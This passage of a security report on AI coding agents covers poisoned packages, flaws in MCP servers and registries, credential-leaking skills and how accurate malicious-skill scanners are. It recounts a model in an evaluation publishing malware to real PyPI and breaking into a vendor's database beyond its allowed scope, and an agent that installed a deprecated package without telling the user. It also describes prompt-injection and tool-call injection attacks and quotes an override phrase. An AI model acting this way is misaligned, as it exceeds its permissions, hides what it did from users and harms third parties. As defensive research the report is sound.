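2. The assistant recommended software that the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation.
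3. The attacker used the session to install credential-stealing malware through a poisoned PyPI package, and also stole GitHub tokens.
4. The attacker released Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads by itself, across about 100 of the company's internal repositories. It stole credentials stored there and the source code of the company's products.
5. The attacker also poisoned a package in the company's official namespace, the part of a registry reserved for its own packages. Another employee installed it, which caused a second infection.

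Mandiant's public case study leaves out when this happened and how the attacker took over the session. The attacker controlled the live session as well as the assistant's suggestions, and used the session to install the malware, so Trent goes too far in concluding that control over the suggestions was enough for the attack. The recommendation may mainly have made the installation look like normal work. The case is weak evidence about how agents choose packages when nobody has hijacked them, but it shows how much damage can follow from one accepted suggestion.

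Mandiant recommends checking any package that an AI suggests against an approved list and a cryptographic checksum, a short value computed from the package's contents. It also advises companies to download packages through an internal repository and to keep long-lived tokens where coding extensions can't read them directly. A list of approved names might not have prevented the second infection, since that package had the company's own name, but its checksum would not have matched that of a clean version.

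### A model that published malware

An agent can also claim an unregistered name itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did this during a security test. The model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

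The model found setup instructions for the fictional company's new developers. The instructions included a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. The model planned to publish a malicious package under that name, wait for one of the company's users to install it, and collect the user's credentials.

The model spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and the first providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried and failed to get money to pay for one. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published the package.

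The package ran on 15 real systems. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors that automatically install new packages to test them. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials to the package, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

*Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), identifies the package as mlflow-ui, which resembles the name of the popular package mlflow. According to Hakan, PyPI's log shows that the registry quarantined it within 18 minutes, while Anthropic's July report says it was available for roughly an hour.

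Anthropic reported in July that the model believed it was in a simulation. The model's written reasoning partly supports this. Early on, the model noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the registry was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claim about the model's beliefs and described the reasoning as biased.

To test this, Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possibility more often but continued at about the same rate. When Anthropic added a line stating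 outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The incident shows a risk in taking package names from set-up instructions. An agent that followed the fictional company's document after the upload would have installed the malware, which had the name the document gave. Slopsquatting exploits the same weakness, except that the unregistered name comes from a model instead of a document. The incident isn't evidence that agents choose bad packages, since the systems that ran the malware were scanners and didn't select it.

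### Could agents check packages better than people do?

An agent could look up the publisher, age, version and known vulnerabilities of every package before installing it, which few developers would do 350 times a month. Some evidence suggests that agents can do useful checks. An OpenClaw agent helped with Koi's audit of ClawHub, and Codex refused to start a dangerous server after inspecting its code, but neither case included a comparison between agents and people.

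An agent may also look up a package and ignore a warning about it. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, described a session in which the agent queried npm and received a message that the package was deprecated. Zorz quotes Cohen as saying, "It installed the package anyway and never told the user."

An instruction to check every package might not solve this. In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 should interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last text in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This was one model in an unusual test, but if the same happens in ordinary coding, an instruction given at the start of a long session could become much less effective before the agent installs anything.

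The agent software could run the checks itself and block an installation whatever the model decides. Cohen suggests that it refuse deprecated servers, or at least warn the user, and also look for ones already on the machine. Users of agent software without the rule would remain exposed. The cases above also need different checks:

| Package | A check that could stop it | A check that could miss it |
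|---|---|---|
| A newly registered invented name | A minimum age for packages | Whether the name exists |
| The old Puppeteer server | Whether its repository is archived | Whether its flaws have CVE entries |
| The poisoned package in the company's namespace | A checksum from an approved version | A list of approved names |
| The package Mythos 5 published | A minimum age for packages | Whether the name matches the set-up instructions |

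Requiring packages to be at least one day old before installation would have blocked the package that Mythos 5 published, which PyPI removed within about an hour. This rule wouldn't stop an attacker who registers an invented name and waits, unless someone reports the package first. It would also delay urgent security updates unless the software made exceptions for them.

Attackers can also publish malware under a genuine package's name. Coker reports that a criminal group steals publishing tokens from automated build systems and uses them to release compromised package versions that pass automated trust checks. An agent could confirm that the name and publisher are correct and that the package has no known vulnerabilities, and still install the malware.

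## How do flaws in legitimate tools and registries expose agents?

A user can lose credentials or files even if the publishers of all their tools are honest. Legitimate tools have bugs, and so do the software that connects to them, the services that host them and the registries that list them. An attacker who finds such a bug can use the access that the user gave to a genuine tool. Some of these attacks need a hostile server at the other end of a connection, but an attacker can get one by taking over an honest operator's server.

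### A sign-in address that ran as a command

The program mcp-remote lets agent software that supports only local MCP servers use remote ones. It runs on the user's machine and passes messages back and forth. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), by a company that sells software supply-chain security, describes how a remote server could use it to run commands on the user's computer:

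1. The developer adds a remote server's address to the agent software's configuration. The software starts mcp-remote, which contacts the server.
2. The server replies that the user must log in.
3. mcp-remote asks the server for the address of its login page.
4. The server sends an address with a command hidden inside it.
5. mcp-remote tries to open the address in a browser. On Windows it does this through PowerShell, a command shell, which runs the hidden command.

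As with MIOU's servers, the attack finishes before the agent calls a tool, so neither a better model nor a confirmation prompt would stop it. The command runs with the developer's access, which includes the SSH key and the GitHub token on the laptop with the Markdown formatter. JFrog could start programs on macOS and Linux but had less control over what they did.

Even if the server's operator was honest, an attacker could hijack the server or, if the connection was unencrypted, alter its replies from the same local network. The maintainer of mcp-remote fixed the flaw promptly in version 0.1.16. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no exploitation on 9 July 2025, but JFrog had published its findings only that day.

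mcp-remote opened the browser with a widely used npm package called open. Someone had reported the package's behaviour on Windows as a risk in 2023, and its maintainers fixed it in version 11. The coding agent OpenCode was still using an older version in 2026 and had almost the same flaw, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026). The attack worked on Windows when a developer started signing in to a remote server.

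Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw in September but described the change as routine and didn't request a CVE entry. Scanners for known vulnerabilities therefore won't flag the old versions, a problem that also affects the deprecated servers that agents install. Anomaly's security policy places user-configured MCP servers "outside our trust boundary". That argument is weak when the server is remote, because a developer who adds one agrees to send it data, not to let it run commands.

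### Tools that accept hostile input

The dangerous input to mcp-remote came from a server, but a tool can also receive dangerous input from the model. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) demonstrates this with an attack called Repeat-After-Me. The attacker asks the model to repeat text formatted as a tool call. When the model does, the agent software runs the call with the attacker's values. The attack worked in all six developer toolkits tested, including LangGraph and CrewAI. A tool therefore has to check its arguments itself, even when they come from the user's own agent.

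To find out how many tools accept inputs they should refuse, Ananto and colleagues built a program that works out from each argument's description what the tool should refuse. For example, if a Markdown formatter's description says that it opens files in the documentation folder, the program gives it paths outside that folder and checks whether it accepts them. Conventional testing tools look for crashes and would miss this bug, because the formatter would open the wrong file without crashing.

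They tested 273 open-source MCP servers and found 508 possible bugs. Manual review removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers:

| What the tool did wrong | Bugs |
|---|---:|
| Returned hostile text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Accepted a path outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Let input create false entries in a log | 58 |
| Sent requests to addresses it should have refused | 7 |
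| Exposed data | 5 |
| Ran input as a system command | 3 |
| Left a temporary file behind | 1 |

About 43% of the servers had at least one bug, but the total of 253 bugs overstates the danger. Unsafe output and false log entries account for 173 of them, and these usually do harm only if a person or another program relies on the text. The 64 path bugs are more serious. For example, a developer might let a formatter run without confirmation because it should open only documentation, and an attacker could then use it to read an SSH key. Only three bugs let input run as a command.

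The 43% figure doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. Ananto and colleagues began with 13,875 listings, kept Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars, and could run only 273 of them. Many of the others needed an account with an outside service, so the sample probably leaves out many servers that hold valuable tokens. During testing, bugs caused one server to delete files outside its workspace and another to close terminal sessions that didn't belong to it.

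### Skills that leak credentials

A skill can expose a credential because its author forgot to remove a line of debugging code. Programmers often print a token to the screen to check that a login has worked, which does little harm on their own machines. When an agent runs the same script, the agent software copies the output into the model's context. An attacker can then use prompt injection to instruct the model to repeat the token or send it somewhere. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a Google Workspace skill that printed both the user's access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

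One study took a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on SkillsMP in February 2026. Automated searches for unsafe handling of credentials in code and text narrowed the sample to 3,156. The researchers then ran each of these in Claude Code with fake credentials, three times normally and three times with an instruction planted in the content the skill processed. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520 leaked credentials. They attributed the leaks to carelessness in 437 skills and to malice in 83.

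Of the 437 careless skills, 352 had problems with printed or logged output. 237 of the skills leaked in at most one of the three normal runs, and counted as vulnerable because they leaked at least once when the researchers planted an instruction. A model that resisted such instructions better would probably have leaked less.

Another 107 skills contained credentials that their authors had written into the files, and some of these skills also leaked credentials through their output. This mainly endangers the authors, since anyone who downloads the skill can use their accounts. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of these cases and suggest that AI coding tools spread the habit. They don't give the rate for skills without embedded credentials, so it's unclear from this figure whether AI makes the mistake more likely.

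After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with embedded credentials. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which don't update when the original does. A credential deleted only from the original skill can therefore still be used until the developer revokes it.

### A client that sends its password to the wrong place

Many programs that connect to MCP servers use the protocol's official developer kits, so a flaw in one kit can affect every program that uses it. In September 2026 the maintainers of the Python kit disclosed a flaw in the kit's sign-in process, which the security company Cycode had found. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) explains how the flaw worked.

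When a program needs to log in, it asks the MCP server which login service to use. The Python kit didn't always check the answer. A malicious server could name the attacker's own login service, or supply details that named the real service but directed the credentials elsewhere. The program would then send the attacker its client secret (effectively its password), the one-time code from the user's login, and a proof key meant to make a stolen code useless. With these, the attacker could get a token from the real service.

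Cycode carried out the whole exchange in a test. The user saw the genuine login page and had no reason to suspect anything. Programs that log in without a person present didn't need the user to approve a sign-in. The token carried all the program's permissions, and the client secret kept working until its owner changed it.

The attack worked only against programs that held credentials for a real service and also connected to a server their owner didn't control. Programs that used only local servers were safe. The article reports no thefts.

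Updating the kit alone didn't fix programs that used either of the two main methods for logging in without a person. Their developers also had to specify which login service the credentials belonged to. Until they did, the new version still trusted the server's answer. In one of the fixed versions, the only warning was a type that Python hides by default.

The official TypeScript kit had a similar problem a month later. Its maintainers published five security notices on 20 October, and KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that three of the flaws required developers to change their own code as well as install the update. One flaw could send a client's responses to a different client. Another made servers accept tokens issued for a different service, because they lacked the check that prevents token passthrough. A company that has installed the latest version could therefore still be vulnerable.

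### Is starting a local server a design flaw?

To start a local server, MCP's developer kits run the command in the agent software's configuration. In April 2026, OX Security reported that the kits run this command whatever it is. The behavior is intentional, but OX called it a design flaw in the protocol. The company says the affected code has more than 150 million downloads.

The protocol's maintainers treat running a command as the normal way to start a local server. Under their security guidance, agent software is responsible for protecting users from malicious commands, for example through an approval step for one-click installation.

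The risk depends mainly on who can write the configuration. On a developer's own laptop, anyone who can edit that file can usually run programs already, so the kit gives them nothing new. But if a website lets customers add MCP servers through a form and passes their entries to the kit, a customer can run commands on the company's machine, which is privilege escalation in the strict sense. A shared code repository falls between these two cases. Four of the pull requests in the Deadbugz campaign tried to make a project's configuration start a hidden script, which would have run on the computers of developers who trusted the project.

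OX is right that the kits leave a dangerous decision to every developer, and some will get it wrong. But that decision is hard to build into a kit. Legitimate and malicious packages start with the same commands, so a list of permitted programs would block little. The seriousness of the problem depends on how many applications let outsiders write the command, which the 150 million downloads don't show. On this evidence, the flaw is in the applications that accept commands from strangers, though safer defaults in the kits would reduce the number of such applications.

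### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German web-hosting company, offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. In autumn 2026 an attacker used a flaw in it to compromise 56 customer projects. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) gives the timeline from the company's reports. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent several days registering accounts and behaving like an ordinary customer. On 27 October the attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the server off.

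The attacker took session tokens, which a service issues after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because customers had already completed it when Mittwald issued the tokens. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach. For a web agency, that could include the sites of many clients who had never used an AI assistant.

In *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, Martin (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. A flaw in the library could also affect other companies that use it. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI, because only seconds passed between some steps, but an ordinary script could have been as fast.

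The attackers returned on the night of 11 to 12 November through a flaw in Mittwald's website, according to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026). The company found no sign that they had reached its internal systems that time. A day later, its other services were back but the MCP server was still offline, and the company had not yet published the detailed report it had promised.

A server with too much authority can also turn a minor break-in into a serious one. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* describes an attacker who entered a test environment at Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure provider. An MCP server there required no login and had administrator rights over the whole group of machines. The attacker later used compromised machine credentials to reach parts of the live system and queried a customer database. Least privilege would have limited the damage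 even without a login requirement.

Attackers are also looking for such servers. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz set up honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks, and captured attempts to run commands and steal credentials. Because the targets were decoys, these findings don't measure how often such attacks succeed against real companies.

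### Flaws in registries

A flaw in a registry can expose many legitimate tools at once, especially if the registry also runs them. In 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found such a flaw in Smithery, a registry that hosts MCP servers for their authors.

An author who wanted Smithery to host a server submitted a repository with a setting that named the folder to build from. Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the repository, so an author could name one outside it and make the build process include files from Smithery's machine. This flaw is called path traversal, and Ananto and colleagues found it 64 times in individual tools.

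One of the exposed files contained a credential for the company that ran Smithery's hosted servers. The credential had far more permissions than the build process needed and gave access to more than 3,000 servers. An attacker could have run code on them and collected the keys that users sent to reach other services. Neither the servers' developers nor their users had made a mistake, and checking a server's source code would not have revealed the flaw. Smithery fixed it after GitGuardian reported it, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

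Registries that only list servers have a different weakness, because the addresses in their listings can go out of date. OX examined 15,465 listings from five registries, which led to 5,095 different hostnames. As its researcher Moshe Siman Tov Bustan writes in The Hacker News, 2.3%, or about 117, no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server. They could send back poisoned descriptions or, if the user had an old version of mcp-remote, a login address containing a command.

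Six domains are a small share of the total, and the article doesn't report how many agents still contact them. OX also found that 0.45% of the hostnames, about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. The people running these servers may be honest, but a company that connects an agent to one could be sending its documents to a stranger's personal computer.

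## How many tools are malicious, and can scanners find them?

Published estimates of the share of agent skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 20%. Most of the gap comes from which registry the researchers examined, when they examined it, and whether they counted proven attacks or suspicious features. The estimates also depend on automated detectors, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of skills by hand. Every count leaves out any malicious skills its detector missed.

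These estimates all cover skills. MCP servers are harder to count, because researchers often can't see the code of a remote server.

### What researchers counted

The most thoroughly checked of the large counts comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two public indexes, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and narrowed them down in stages:

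1. Software searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting API keys or downloading and running code. A language model also looked for instructions that manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran those skills in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers examined all 762 and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged that it was. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the original collection.

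The indexes later removed all 157. The true number of malicious skills was probably higher, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also rechecked a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed. In 1.9% of that sample they found attacks that the test had missed, which suggests about 80 more across all 4,130. Another 93.2% of the sample contained "dormant triggers", code that hadn't run during the 60-second test. These skills aren't necessarily malicious, because plenty of legitimate code runs only under certain conditions. If every candidate with dormant triggers were malicious, about 4% of all the skills studied would be malicious.

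Estimates for ClawHub in early February are much higher. In Koi's audit, 11.9% of the skills were malicious. At almost the same time, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) from the security company Snyk scanned the 3,984 skills that ClawHub had ever hosted. Their best-known figure, in *Technical Report*, is that 13.4% had at least one critical issue. An issue was critical if the scanner detected prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download, and a download from an unfamiliar GitHub user could count as suspicious.

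Snyk's staff confirmed 76 skills (1.9%) as malicious but didn't have time to review everything the scanner flagged. Koi's larger count from the same registry suggests many of the unreviewed skills were malicious too.

Other counts cover more skills or sample them differently. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that the security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills for its report on the first half of 2026. *MalSkills* (2026) introduces a detector of the same name, whose developers ran it on about 150,000 skills from seven registries and then checked the results by hand. The table also includes the deliberately malicious skills that Chen and colleagues found in a random sample of SkillsMP, and the verdicts that Koc and colleagues published from ClawHub's automated review.

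| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | What was counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Koi | Early February | 2,857 | Confirmed malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 12 February | 17,022 | Leaked credentials deliberately | 83 | 0.49% |
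| ESET, in Expert Insights | First half | About 900,000 | Flagged as malicious | Over 3,000 | 0.33% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | Automated verdict of malicious | 206 | 0.31% |
| *MalSkills* | Published in March | About 150,000 | Confirmed malicious | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | January | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

Apart from the early ClawHub figures, the reported shares of malicious skills range from 0.16% to 0.49%. That range is fairly narrow for such different methods, although the detectors may all miss the same kinds of attack. At those rates, an index the size of SkillsMP, which has 1.6 million listings, would contain roughly 2,600 to 7,800 malicious skills.

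### Why the estimates differ

A single attacker can change the share of malicious skills in a small registry. ClawHub had fewer than 3,000 skills when the ClawHavoc campaign added 335 malicious ones. Even in the much larger collection that Liu and colleagues studied, one publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each of which impersonated a different brand. Without that publisher, the share would have been 0.07%. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues gathered from ClawHub for their benchmark.

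A user's risk depends on which tools they install, so the share of malicious listings is a poor guide to it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but they saw malicious skills on ClawHub with significant download counts.

Some of the highest figures, such as Cisco's, may divide a later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". Koi counted 824 in mid-February, out of more than 10,700 skills, which is under 8%. If 800 skills were 20% of ClawHub, it would have contained about 4,000, close to its size at the start of February. Unit 42 also cites a 17% estimate from the security company Bitdefender, based on skills it analysed in the first few weeks after OpenClaw's release.

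A broad definition can raise the number much further. Unit 42 compared what 49,943 OpenClaw skills declared with what they did, and found at least one mismatch in 80% of them. A mismatch can be a sign of an attack, but it can also mean that the author forgot to mention a network connection. A rate this high reflects poor documentation more than it does the number of attackers.

The measured share of malicious skills also depends on how researchers collect their sample. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) analyses 35,878 skills that were submitted to the service. People often submit files because they already suspect them, and an automated system may submit everything it handles, so the share of malicious skills among submissions can't be applied to a registry's whole catalogue.

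### How the detectors work

The oldest kind of detector compares files with known malware by computing each file's hash and looking it up in a list. VirusTotal (2026) describes a plugin for agents that can block files this way, but only if their exact hashes are already on the list. Signatures can also catch altered copies because they match a distinctive part of a malicious program.

Both methods rarely flag legitimate tools, but they can only catch malware that someone has already discovered. They also have little to match in a skill written entirely in English. According to ESET's *security in ai agent platforms*, only a small subset of VirusTotal's scanning engines can analyse and block malicious skills.

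Static analysis examines code without running it. For example, a static scanner might flag a script that reads an API key and then sends data to an outside address. This can reveal malware that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag legitimate tools, many of which need a key to use an online service. In tests by Liu and colleagues, at most 1.1% of the skills that the best purely static method flagged were malicious.

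A language model can read the instructions and the code together. VirusTotal's Code Insight uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash for this. It starts with SKILL.md, follows references to scripts and other files, and summarises what the skill does, regardless of what its author claims (VirusTotal). Unlike a list of forbidden commands, a model can flag a network connection because a calculator has no need for one. But it can misjudge what a skill needs, and the text it reads may come from an attacker.

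The fourth method is to run the skill in a sandbox and watch what it does. Liu and colleagues recorded network connections, file access and system calls, and ran each skill several times with different inputs. If a fake SSH key left the container, they had direct evidence of theft. In August, Zenity (2026) launched AI Total, a free service that also runs skills in a contained environment.

A sandbox reveals only what happens during the test. The Deadbugz server did nothing malicious until its fourth call. Malware may also detect the sandbox and do nothing. Instructions are harder to test than code because their effect depends on the agent's model. When Guo and colleagues built malicious skills for their benchmark, 94.5% of those with harmful code showed the intended behaviour in a sandbox, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on instructions.

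### Why harmful content can look harmless

A reviewer usually can't judge an action without knowing the tool's purpose. A Markdown formatter that uploads documents to a server could be stealing them, or it could be formatting them there and say so in its description. Guo and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in detecting malicious skills is deciding whether the advertised task justifies the action.

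The harmful part can also be tiny. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate presentation skill whose instructions were 98.3% identical to the original. The attacker had added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes another skill in which one configuration line sent financial queries through the attacker's server. A reviewer could mistake that line for an ordinary network setting.

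People may not see all the text an agent receives, because a web page can display a skill's Markdown file without its comments. In other skills, the harmful part is outside the package, as it was in AIR's landing-page skill.

Attackers don't need much technical expertise to make a malicious skill. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, and only 15 of them used disguised code. But 115 of the 157 could do things their documentation gave no hint of, most often contacting an undisclosed address. Comparing a skill's documentation with its behaviour is therefore a promising way to find candidates for review, although it could also flag many harmless ones, since the mismatch rate on OpenClaw's registry is 80%.

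### Three scanners on ClawHub

The malware campaigns of early 2026 led ClawHub to add automated screening. It now uses VirusTotal, a static scanner, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. ClawScan combines their results with information about the skill's origin and publisher. A language model then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious, and ClawHub blocks downloads of skills rated malicious.

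Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published results for 67,453 skills as of 31 May. ClawScan judged 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, for example because it has broad permissions or an unclear description.

The three scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. SkillSpector accounts for much of the disagreement because it flagged nearly half the registry. But VirusTotal and the static scanner also overlapped very little. Of the skills that either one flagged, only 6.5% were flagged by both.

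| Scanner | Flagged, all skills | Flagged, suspicious verdict | Flagged, malicious verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static scanner | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| None of the three | 47.2% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in what each scanner examines. VirusTotal mainly checks a skill's files for malware, while SkillSpector checks what the skill's instructions and permissions would let an agent do. SkillSpector gave its highest risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, but ClawScan rated the same skill clean. Both results are reasonable because the skill handles sensitive data but does so openly.

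These results can't show which scanner is right, because no human checked the dataset's verdicts. ClawScan also had access to the scanners' findings when it produced its verdicts, so VirusTotal's 72.8% isn't an independent measure of how much malware it catches. For a quarter of the malicious verdicts, none of the scanners had flagged anything, and ClawScan relied on other information. The malicious category also includes some skills that wouldn't harm the person who installs them, such as one for getting past websites' defences against bots.

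Outside researchers have found malicious skills that ClawHub's screening missed, including the five that Unit 42 reported. One of the TradingView skills received a "Pass" despite its ClawHavoc-style prerequisite. Another contained a file so large that many scanners would skip it. Registries can guard against this by holding back any file their scanners can't fully read.

*MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that screen their listings: ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory. These cases show that malicious skills get past screening but not how often, since that also depends on how many the registries had already stopped.

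### Detectors on a benchmark

To measure how much a detector misses, researchers need skills they already know are malicious. *MalSkillBench*, by Guo and colleagues, contains 3,944 of them. Attackers published 703, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The team generated the other 3,214 using a language model with its safety training removed, giving it real malware and published prompt injections as examples.

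The researchers tested each generated skill in a sandbox. A coding agent loaded the skill and received an ordinary request, while software recorded network connections, file access and commands. The researchers accepted the skill if this record, or another model's assessment of what had happened, confirmed the harmful behaviour. If the attack consisted only of text, they also accepted the skill when the agent recognised it as malicious and refused to follow it.

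They then tested nine scanners, some in more than one mode, on these skills and on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they assumed to be harmless. The table shows six of the twelve results:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Good skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, model mode | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
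| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static mode | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that caught most of the malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Attention Tracker, a prompt injection defence that Guo and colleagues also tested, caught 100% of the malicious skills because it flagged every skill in the benchmark.

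Most scanners detected malicious code more reliably than malicious instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. Cisco's static mode caught 46.9% and 18.7%, respectively. Sentry's full mode was the exception, catching 97.6% of the skills with malicious instructions. The paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its summary that the strongest detector "collapses" on such attacks.

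The ranking changes completely on the 703 skills that attackers had published. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of these, and Snyk's scanner 77.2%. Most of them delivered conventional malware through a false prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught three of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. VirusTotal would protect a registry well against another ClawHavoc, but an attacker who writes something new could easily evade it.

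Vendors' own tests can overstate a scanner's accuracy for the same reason. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that Snyk's critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of Snyk's confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular skills. But Snyk had used those detectors to find the malicious skills, so the test excluded any attacks they had missed. The drop to 28.7% on the benchmark may also reflect a different configuration, since Snyk's study used language models as well as rules.

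The benchmark also has weaknesses. One model generated most of its malicious skills, and real attackers may write different ones. Its benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so VirusTotal's measured false-alarm rate of 0.1% is probably too low. In the ClawHub data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawScan marked as clean.

### Why most alarms can be false

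Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious tools are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious tools and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, which is better than any scanner managed on the benchmark. The table applies these illustrative rates to 100,000 tools, first with a malicious share like the one Liu and colleagues found and then with one like Koi's:

| Illustrative result | 160 malicious tools (0.16%) | 12,000 malicious tools (12%) |
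|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious tools flagged | 152 | 11,400 |
| Good tools flagged | 1,997 | 1,760 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7% | 87% |
| Malicious tools missed | 8 | 600 |
| Share of unflagged tools that are malicious | 0.008% | 0.7% |

The scanner is the same in both columns. Only the share of malicious tools differs. If *p* is that share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

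*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, nearly all the tools are good, so 2% of the good tools is far more than 95% of the malicious ones.

The last row matters to someone installing a tool. In both registries, a tool that passes the scan is about 20 times less likely to be malicious than an unscanned one. But a tool that passes in the heavily attacked registry still has a 0.7% chance of being malicious, compared with 0.16% for an unscanned tool in the other registry.

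If Sentry's full mode performed as it did in the benchmark, it would catch 157 of the 160 malicious tools in the first registry but also flag over 23,000 good ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. About a quarter of VirusTotal's alarms would be real, but it would miss 125 of the malicious tools.

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a company called Workloft ran SkillSpector, without its optional language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scanner produced 276 high or critical findings, but none of the items was malicious. Seven findings pointed to real weaknesses, such as older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms, some of them triggered by skills that quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent about it. But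 when Workloft planted ten malicious skills, the scanner blocked nine of them.

Real alarms can outnumber false ones even when malicious skills are rare. *MalSkills* flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and its developers confirmed that 400 of them (65%) were malicious. The share was this high because the detector wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of good skills. However, a detector can keep false alarms low by flagging only obvious cases, and nobody knows how many malicious skills this one missed in those registries.

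### Using scan results

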